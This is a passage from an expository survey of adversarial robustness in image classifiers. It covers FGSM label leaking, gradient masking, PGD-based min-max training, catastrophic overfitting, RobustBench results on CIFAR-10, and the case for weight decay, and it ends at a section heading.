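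When they trained and tested with FGSM itself, the network classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 8/255, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so simple that the network can learn to recognise the pattern it leaves and work out the label from it. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, or when it took many steps.

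That explanation is probably incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even for attacks that did not use the true label. Its measurements suggest that after one-step training, a step in the FGSM direction can lower the loss.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

An invented example with one pixel shows how this can happen. The attacker can move the pixel by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss is 0.2 at the original value. To the right, the loss dips to 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, then climbs to 3 at the edge of the budget. To the left, it rises to 0.25 at a distance of 0.05, then falls to 0.1 at the edge. The gradient at the original value points left, so FGSM jumps to the left edge and misses the adversarial example on the right. The loss there is 0.1, lower than at the original value. An attacker who started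 from a random point would land on the right-hand slope nearly half the time and then follow it up to 3.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that one-step training produces loss surfaces so sharply curved near each image that one-step attacks miss the changes that would fool the network. The paper calls this outcome a degenerate global minimum. The training loss is as low as it would be if the network resisted every allowed change, so the loss alone can't be used to tell whether the network is robust.

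They measured the curvature on the network from the ImageNet experiment. Against an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% against the network trained on one-step attacks. That network's gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10), so it had not vanished as it does in a distilled network, but it gave the wrong direction.

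Two simple attacks exposed the weakness. One-step examples made on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors, while the white-box one-step attack caused only 26.6%. White-box attacks are normally stronger, so this is a strong sign of gradient masking. The 2014 maxout network had shown a smaller gap in the same direction, with 19.6% errors on transferred examples and 17.9% on its own. The second attack uses half the budget for a random step, to get away from the curved region, and the rest for one gradient step. It raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

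The same tests help explain label leaking. If the network had only learned to recognise the FGSM pattern, its adversarial examples should have fooled other networks just as often as those made on an ordinary network. But its one-step examples caused 31.1% errors on Inception v4, against 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3, so the attack itself had become weaker.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of examples from that attack, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues then generated some of the training examples on other, already trained networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. For a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, the highest error over a range of transfer attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step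 training and 27.0% with examples from other networks. However, white-box attacks with a random step or several steps still succeeded.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues began from what a robust network should achieve and derived the training method from it. They wrote the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

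where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the allowed change with the highest loss for each image. The outer problem is the defender's, to find weights that make this highest loss small on average.

If the loss $-\log p_y$ stays below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every allowed change to an image, the correct class always has more than half the probability, which guarantees that the image has no adversarial example within the budget. FGSM training fits the same formula, approximating the inner problem with a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, in the following loop.

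1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run $k$ steps of PGD on each image.
4. Compute the weight gradient of the loss on the altered images, with the original labels, and update the weights once.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

The attack takes $k = 7$ steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and $k = 40$ steps on MNIST. The network trains only on altered images. Each time an image is reused, the attack starts from a new random point and runs against the network's updated weights.

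The method depends on PGD finding a perturbation whose loss is close to the maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, in directions from the original image that were nearly at right angles to each other, but their final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, but gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find it.

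### Why an approximate attack is enough

Step 4 of the loop treats the altered image as a constant, although the best attack changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted this limitation in FGSM training. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so the weight update does not account for how the attack will change in response.

A result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem says that anticipation is unnecessary if the attack is the strongest one allowed. The gradient of the worst-case loss is then simply the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. Logistic regression allows a check, because its worst-case loss has the exact formula $\zeta(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys)$. Differentiating that formula with respect to one weight $w_i$ gives

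$$\sigma\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys\big)\,\big(\varepsilon\, \text{sign}(w_i) - y x_i\big)$$

We can also hold the worst-case image fixed, with pixels $x'_i = x_i - \varepsilon y\, \text{sign}(w_i)$, and differentiate the ordinary loss there with respect to $w_i$. This gives $\sigma(-ys')\,(-y x'_i)$, where $s'$ is the score of the altered image. The two expressions are equal because $y^2 = 1$ and $-ys' = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys$.

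In a deep network, PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that this still gives a useful update, because a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region. The theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, so the update lowers the loss on a real adversarial example. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss. The loss of these networks has kinks, but training almost never lands exactly on one. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training, as the argument predicts.

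The point FGSM reaches may not be even a local maximum of the loss, so lowering the loss there may not lower it elsewhere within the budget. When the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same point as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the FGSM and PGD losses on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. During FGSM training, the two losses were about equal early on but later moved far apart. During PGD training, they stayed close throughout.

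### Why larger networks do better

A simple boundary is often enough to separate the training images. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD attacks, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training.

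On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one ten times as wide. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of the standard network from 92.7% to 79.4%, and that of the wide one from 95.2% to 87.3%. The wide network was also a little more robust, with 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD compared with 43.7% for the standard one. Size alone did not help against strong attacks, however, as the wide network scored 3.5% under the same attack after ordinary training.

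The robust MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than cut off pixel values below a threshold, and small changes to dark pixels did not affect its output. The weights became sparse without any penalty to encourage sparsity. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without training on attacks, PGD fooled it on every test image.

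Tramèr and colleagues found that simply rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white before classification gave similar robustness without training on attacks. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a pixel from 0 or 1 past 0.5, so rounding undoes most of the attack. MNIST is therefore an unusually easy case, and the CIFAR-10 results are a better test of training on attacks.

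### The results of 2017

The wide network trained on FGSM, which takes one gradient step, correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 95.1% of images attacked with FGSM, but 0.0% of images attacked with PGD, which takes many steps.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
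| Stronger PGD (100 steps from 20 starts, or 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

In these results, accuracy fell gradually as the attack got stronger, and transferred examples did less damage than white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are sound. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was still low, and Mądry and colleagues called it "far from satisfactory".

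Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by less than two percentage points. RobustBench now lists that network's robust accuracy as 44.04%.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) also evaluated robustness with mixed-integer programming, which checks every allowed change and so does not depend on attacks. They trained small MNIST networks on attacks and computed their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The PGD-trained network's exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, compared with 97.66% measured with PGD. The calculation was too slow at a budget of 0.3 or on larger datasets.

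### The price of the extra steps

An ordinary training step computes one gradient, with respect to the weights. Training with $k$ attack steps adds $k$ gradients with respect to the pixels, so each update takes about $k + 1$ times as much computation. On one graphics card, Wong and colleagues measured 25.4 seconds for a pass through CIFAR-10 with one attack step and 104.9 seconds with seven. A method that gets both kinds of gradient from a single computation, and so needs about as much computation per update as ordinary training, took 13.1 seconds. The other two took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long, close to the predicted 2 and 8.

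Slow schedules had also made training take longer. On the same card, the original CIFAR-10 code would have taken nearly 83 hours. With a faster schedule for the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and lower-precision arithmetic, seven-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. But that was for a small network on small images, and the factor of eight applies at every scale, so there was still a strong incentive to go back to a single step.

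### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that training with a single gradient step could work after all if the attack started from a random point within the perturbation budget. They trained the following CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
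|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The networks that ended at zero were robust for part of their training, then lost all their robust accuracy, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. It happens within a few passes through the data, and *SORA* (2026) notes that accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly at the same time, so a developer who tracks only the training attack would think training was going well. Stopping at the first sign of collapse saved some of the robustness. The network in the table's first row reached 38.86% robust accuracy that way, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

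The random start mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it does not prevent the collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM shows the network too narrow a range of changes, since it moves every pixel by the full budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that ten-step training did as well without the variety (50.64% against 50.48%). It argues instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and a straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. That would also explain the collapse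 with steps of 16/255, which always push pixels to the edge of the budget.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) emphasizes recovery from collapse. FGSM training without a random start stayed robust when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches each time a collapse began. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026) still considered a systematic explanation missing. It likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern in its input, an idea close to the original account of label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) offers an explanation based on the weights.

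### CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 2026

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the fixed set of strong attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, and lowers the figure when another attack fools the network more often. In April 2026, its top-ranked network was from 2024. The table compares that network with earlier ones and an undefended one.

| Year of publication | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
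|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
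| Undefended | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Four rows of the table share one architecture, so network size doesn't explain any of the rise from 57.14% to 70.69% between them. Most of the rise came with more and better training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network trained on attacks tends to gradually lose robustness on new images as training goes on. This is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting. Image quality matters as well as quantity, since the 50 million generated images used in 2023 did better than the 100 million used in 2021.

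Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the network in first place, turned this into a formula. They still used a PGD loop, with ten steps and some ordinary weight decay, and fitted the loss under attack to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The terms with $N$ and $D$ shrink as networks and datasets grow, and $E$ does not. $B$ and $E$ both depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fit implied that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights and more images then reached 71.59%, about a point above the earlier network with 267 million weights, for the same amount of training computation.

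The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. They used a little over $10^{21}$ operations for their best network.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. The attack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to name what these attacked images showed. Assuming people get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, either because no object was clear or because the picture now seemed to show something else. Removing those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The panel was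 small and not very independent, but the result undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows, at least when the attacked network is robust.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has shrunk from 43 percentage points in 2018 to 20, but it is larger on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

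A standard objection to attack-based training was that it lowered clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 this loss has become much smaller. The best robust network in the table is only 1.1 points below the undefended one. That gap understates the loss, because the undefended network is smaller and had no extra images, and the best undefended classifiers label nearly all images correctly. Work on improved training still reports some loss, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls a common trade-off. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), however, clean and robust accuracy rose together when the network also learned from the internal representations of an image generator.

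### Outside the trained budget

The min-max objective covers only the changes the defender includes in it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply just above the trained budget of 0.3. Training for a larger budget is possible but yields less robustness for the computation it takes. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ten-step training on CIFAR-10 gave a small network 46.95% robust accuracy at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

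Robustness in one norm is also weak evidence of robustness in another. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, kept good accuracy under $L_2$ changes of length up to 4.5. They tested this only with PGD, and the result is hard to take at face value, since Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST only 2.83 apart in $L_2$ distance. The thresholding filters in the network's first layer have no gradient for pixels below the threshold, so PGD may have missed $L_2$ changes that would fool the network.

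Some changes that matter in practice exceed any small perturbation budget. Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, though a person barely notices. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to such rotations and translations.

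## Weight decay tested again in 2018

By early 2018, attack-based training was the only kind of defence that had held up against strong white-box attacks, and few researchers still took weight decay seriously. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin of University College London thought the field had dropped it too soon, as did Angus Galloway and Graham Taylor of the University of Guelph. Galloway, Taylor and Tanay made the strongest case for it. They argued that weight decay is the sounder method because it behaves predictably at any strength and helps against kinds of attack not used in training. They thought attack-based training protects against one kind of attack and can leave a model weaker against others.

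### A boundary that leans

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had worked out the geometry behind this argument two years earlier. They disputed the 2014 explanation that an attack does more damage when a linear model adds up more pixels. They pointed out that an ordinary image's score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the attack's effect to that score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. At both sizes, a linear support vector machine had a 2.7% error rate, and the changes needed to fool it looked equally large to a person.

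Their own explanation is that the boundary lies too close to the images. Suppose that images have two pixels. The first is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the second is always 0.5. The sensible score is $x_1 - 0.5$, which puts the boundary 0.5 away from every image. The score $(x_1 - 0.5) + 10(x_2 - 0.5)$ gives each image the same value as the first score, because the second term is always zero. But its boundary is tilted by 84 degrees, and a change of length 0.05, almost all of it in the second pixel, is enough to flip the predicted class.

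Real images vary at least a little in every direction, but the argument still holds. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data with a million times less variance in one direction than in another. They calculated that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the class of only 0.2% of images, so test accuracy would barely be affected.

The strength of the weight decay penalty controlled how far the boundary between 3s and 7s tilted. Support vector machines were trained at seven penalty strengths and compared with a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer to the input. The angle between the two classifiers' boundaries was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and 83 degrees with a weak one. Test error was lowest at a strength between these two.

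### What the size of the weights does during training

Halving all the weights of a finished linear classifier leaves its boundary where it was, so a preference for small weights needs another justification. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, supply one. If $d(x)$ is the ordinary distance from an image to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, then the score is

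$$s(x) = \lVert w \rVert_2 \, d(x)$$

The length of the weight vector therefore sets the scale of distance in the loss. The following table compares the influence of two images on the boundary in logistic regression. An image's influence is $\sigma(-\lVert w \rVert_2\, y\, d(x))$, up to a common factor.

| Length of the weight vector | Correctly classified, 2 units from the boundary | Misclassified by 0.1 units |
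|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With little weight decay, the weights grow large, and only misclassified images have much influence on training. Training then moves the boundary to correct the last few mistakes, and the easiest way to do this is often to tilt it along a direction in which the images vary little. With strong weight decay, the weights stay small, and images that are already safely classified influence training almost as much as misclassified ones.

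Attack-based training changes a different part of the loss. Against an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

$$\zeta\big(-\lVert w \rVert_2\,(y\,d(x) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which moves every image a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side. With a weight vector of length 10 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the image 2 units from the boundary still has almost no pull. At $\varepsilon = 2.5$ it pulls with a strength of 0.99, as if the model had misclassified it. Galloway and colleagues object that the shift is the same for every image, however near the boundary it lies. Too large a shift puts all the data on the wrong side, and training becomes unstable. They think that $\varepsilon$ should depend on each image's distance from the average of its class.

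They extend the scaling argument to networks. In a network of $l$ layers with rectified linear units and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $a > 0$ multiplies the logits by $a^l$. Shrinking the weights of a four-layer network by 10% therefore shrinks its logits by about a third, which is the same as raising the softmax temperature. Weight decay thus counteracts the extreme confidence that ruined the gradients of distilled networks.

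### How robust the nearest-centroid boundary is

When the weights are very short, the softplus loss is almost a straight line over the whole dataset, and minimising it comes to maximising the average of $y\,d(x)$. Tanay and Griffin call this average the adversarial distance. For two classes of equal size with average images $i$ and $j$, it is

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert j - i \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

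where $\theta$ is the tilting angle, measured from the nearest-centroid boundary. The distance is greatest at $\theta = 0$, and it vanishes as the angle approaches 90 degrees. (The maximum, half the distance between the two averages, is also the first term of the bound that Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015.) In this sense the nearest-centroid classifier is the most robust linear classifier, and very strong weight decay leads to it.

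But the average distance is an odd measure of robustness. Misclassified images contribute negative distances, and when the classes are equal in size, the boundary's offset drops out of the formula. Sliding the boundary until every image falls into one class would therefore leave $d_{\text{adv}}$ unchanged. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that this explains why their most heavily penalised models had very high error rates on some pairs of digits, such as 1s and 8s.

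An attacker with a fixed budget can only succeed on images close enough to the boundary, whatever the average distance is. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits an older theorem for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, in which the most robust classifier is the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training image. The smallest and average distances can favour very different classifiers. In a 2016 experiment, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of an easy artificial dataset with random noise. A support vector machine that had to separate every image leaned at 87 degrees, while one that could ignore some of them leaned at 3 degrees. The first had the larger smallest distance but a tiny average distance. Its guarantee covered only the training images, and the second classifier was clearly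 better on new ones.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that when two equally common classes have the same bell-shaped spread in all directions, the nearest-centroid rule has the lowest error both without an attack and under $L_2$ attack. The best linear rule against $L_\infty$ attacks is different. It shrinks each difference between the class averages towards zero by twice the attack budget, because the attacker can move both classes towards each other. Pixels where the difference is smaller than twice the budget are dropped. A nearest-centroid classifier keeps those pixels, so an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can exploit them all.

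### Threes and sevens

Galloway and colleagues tested these ideas on the task from the 2014 paper, logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25. They set the starting weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7 and trained for 10,000 steps with an $L_2$ penalty coefficient of 0.05. They also trained models from random starting weights with much heavier penalties, and others on FGSM examples.

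| Model | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 result | 1.6% | 99% |
| Centroid start, $L_2$ decay of 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, $L_2$ decay of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, $L_1$ decay of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| $L_1$ decay of 32 | not given | 25% |
| Training on FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

FGSM is the strongest possible $L_\infty$ attack on a linear model, so no better attack can overturn these figures. The result corrects the 2014 account, since strong weight decay clearly made the model harder to fool. The improvement was still modest, because a model with 59% error on a two-class problem does worse than guessing. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to half of that at the same clean accuracy.

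Galloway and colleagues reply that the FGSM figure alone is weak evidence of robustness. They attacked the models again by setting a few pixels to full brightness, choosing the positions of the largest positive and negative weights. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance or below. The undefended 2014-style model resisted this attack but failed against FGSM. The model with $L_2$ decay did reasonably well against both.

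The reason is how each method spreads the weights. An $L_\infty$ attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model with 784 weights of 0.02 and one with 40 weights of 0.392 are equally vulnerable to it. But turning 20 black pixels white can shift the first model's score by at most 0.4, and the second's by up to 7.84. FGSM training drove most of the weights to zero and left a few large ones.

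The comparison is weaker evidence against attack-based training than it seems. Heavy $L_1$ decay produced similar weights with the same weakness, so the weakness comes from protecting a linear model against $L_\infty$ changes, whether by decay or by training on attacks. Galloway and colleagues also describe taking the pixel positions from the weights of the two vulnerable models. They don't mention choosing new positions for the model with $L_2$ decay, whose own largest weights would have been a better target.

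Their preference for $L_2$ over $L_1$ decay depends on which attacks they consider important. But even against $L_\infty$ attacks alone, the better penalty depends on the data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares bounds on the error of linear models. If the true classifier depends on only a few inputs, an $L_1$ penalty gives the better bound under attack, and its advantage grows with the size of the allowed perturbation. If the true classifier depends on most inputs and each example has few non-zero values, the $L_2$ penalty gives the better bound even under attack.

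Later theory supports the central claim about linear models. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more inputs than examples and perfectly accurate labels. It splits the error in the learned weights into a part along the direction of the true weights and a part at right angles to it. Without an attacker, the two parts count equally and the best $L_2$ penalty is practically zero. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ makes the right-angled part count at least $1 + \varepsilon^2$ times as much. A penalty reduces that part faster than it increases the other, so some weight decay always lowers the error under attack. The right-angled part corresponds closely to Tanay and Griffin's lean, and here it increases the error under attack even though there are no noisy examples to overfit.

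### LeNet with a thousand times more decay

Tanay and Griffin also returned to the 2014 claim that weight decay does nothing useful. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, once with an $L_2$ decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1, keeping everything else the same. After 50 passes through the data, the network with the stronger decay had a test error of 1.2%, against 1.6% for the other. Its training and test errors were about equal, so it was no longer overfitting.

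The $L_2$ decay of 0.1 is hard to compare with the $L_1$ coefficient of 0.0025 that Goodfellow and colleagues had found too large for their maxout network. An $L_1$ penalty pulls on every weight with the same force, here 0.0025. $L_2$ decay pulls in proportion to the weight's size, so a decay of 0.1 pulls on a weight of 0.02 with a force of 0.002. The 2014 penalty was therefore stronger on weights smaller than 0.025 in magnitude.

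Tanay and Griffin first adjusted each network's softmax temperature so that its median confidence on test images was 0.95, which kept a difference in confidence from being mistaken for a difference in robustness. They then took one example of each digit and followed the gradient until the network gave the next digit a probability of 0.95. The heavily penalised network needed larger changes, and the changes looked more like parts of digits. But they judged only ten images per network, by eye, and they give no robust accuracy. They conclude that heavy weight decay is "clearly not the panacea" but does help in simple cases.

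### The small network on CIFAR-10

In their boldest comparison, Galloway and colleagues tested a small network against the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD attacks. The small network had four layers and about 185,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the wide one. With an $L_2$ decay of 0.001, it was more accurate than the wide network in two situations.

The small network first did better under PGD attacks with budgets above about 40/255, five times the budget used to train the wide network. This is little evidence of robustness, because the small network's accuracy had already fallen to around 15% at 16/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attack also took only 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 40/255 from its random starting point. Above that budget it could not use its full allowance, and the measured accuracies are a poor guide to the worst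 case. At commonly used budgets, the wide network was more accurate.

The second was under random pixel swaps, with each colour value moving separately. The small network was more accurate than the wide one when more than about 11% of the values had moved. With 26% swapped, it classified 63.1% of images correctly, against 31.7% for the wide network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks and 15.4% for the same wide network after ordinary training. The difference is large and useful, but random swaps measure tolerance of noise, since they involve no search for a harmful change. The figures also count against the claim that attack-based training makes other weaknesses worse, because it doubled the wide network's accuracy here.

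JSMA, the saliency-map attack, does search, and its success rates on the two networks differed much less. In a test on 100 images with up to 1% of the values changed, it reached its target in 28.4% of attempts on the wide network and 26.9% on the small one. In a test on only ten images with up to 5% changed, the rates were 89% and 88%.

Galloway and colleagues trained the small network with both weight decay and PGD examples, although the paper's title suggests that it relied on weight decay alone. They trained it normally for the first 50 passes through the data and on PGD examples for the remaining 200, using the same seven steps and 8/255 budget as Mądry and colleagues. They describe the same procedure for the version without weight decay, and they later attribute the rough texture of that version's filters to PGD training. Their abstract says that the two approaches "can be combined to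 yield one small model". Both small networks also used label smoothing, which replaces the usual labels with slightly softer ones.

The comparison with the wide network is therefore between two networks trained on attacks, which differ in size, depth, weight decay and label smoothing. It does not show that weight decay can replace attack-based training on CIFAR-10. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the advantage under pixel swaps.

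The fair test of weight decay compares the two small networks, which differ only in the penalty. Under 20-step PGD, decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy at budgets below 16/255, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. Beyond 16/255, the network without decay did better, but both were close to chance accuracy. Decay also helped under pixel swaps at every strength. These gains came on top of training on attacks.

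### Batch normalisation and larger images

Galloway and Tanay returned to the subject a year later with other co-authors. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, examine a standard technique that rescales each unit's values to a common average and spread within every batch of training images. It speeds up training, and its inventors had suggested that it allows developers to reduce other regularisation, weight decay included. On CIFAR-10, a network called VGG8 classified 52.9% of images correctly under a weak PGD attack without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher. (The budget was 0.03 on a pixel scale from −2 to 2, or roughly 2/255 in the usual units.)

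They then enlarged MNIST digits to test whether vulnerability has to increase with image size. A linear classifier on 28-by-28 images had 53.9% accuracy under FGSM. On images four times as wide, its accuracy was about a tenth of that without weight decay, but returned to 53.9% with a decay of 0.05. The weight decay coefficient that worked rose nearly in proportion to the number of pixels. Larger images are farther apart, which affects the loss in the same way as a longer weight vector, and stronger decay cancels this effect.

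The same coefficients also worked on a network with two hidden layers, which they attacked with 100 small gradient steps.

| Image width | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy, no decay | Clean accuracy, with decay | Accuracy under attack, no decay | Accuracy under attack, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | 98.2% | 97.6% | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| 56 | Yes | 98.2% | 96.2% | 8.6% | 66.2% |
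| 84 | No | 98.3% | 97.0% | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 | Yes | 98.3% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% |

This is the best result for weight decay in any of these papers, and it comes from a real network that was not trained on attacks. Without batch normalisation, weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 points or more and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since weight decay makes a network less confident. But the attack budget was 0.1 after rescaling the pixels to unit variance, or about 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is a tenth of the standard MNIST budget. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation.

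### Pixels and features

Tanay and Griffin had identified a limit of the method in 2016. When they whitened the data before training, a common step that stretches it until it varies equally in every direction, the $L_2$ penalty no longer acted differently on the directions in which the data had originally varied little. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5% and leaned at 90 degrees, and changes of length about $10^{-18}$ could fool it. They concluded that the penalty helps only when it acts directly on pixels. In a deep network, every layer after the first works on features computed by earlier layers, so a short weight vector there does not imply a long distance in pixels.

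In 2018 Tanay and Griffin wrote that, in their experience with larger models, weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. They could not tell whether the problem was fundamental or superficial, perhaps fixable by scaling the logits better.

Researchers also disagree about how training on attacks affects the lean of the decision boundary. Galloway and colleagues think it makes networks fit directions in which the data hardly vary, and they cite the rough filters of their small network trained without weight decay. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) instead proposes that training on attacks removes the lean along those directions, which would explain why the input gradients of such networks look more like real images. Both views are conjectures about deep networks, whose boundaries can't be described by a single angle.

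Measurements of the weights are harder to reconcile with the case for strong decay. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks trained on attacks have larger weights than ordinary ones, even with a weight decay of 0.01, which is strong enough to make training fail. It suggests that networks with small weights cannot fit adversarial examples of their training images.

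## The 2018 audit of published defences, and how defences are tested now

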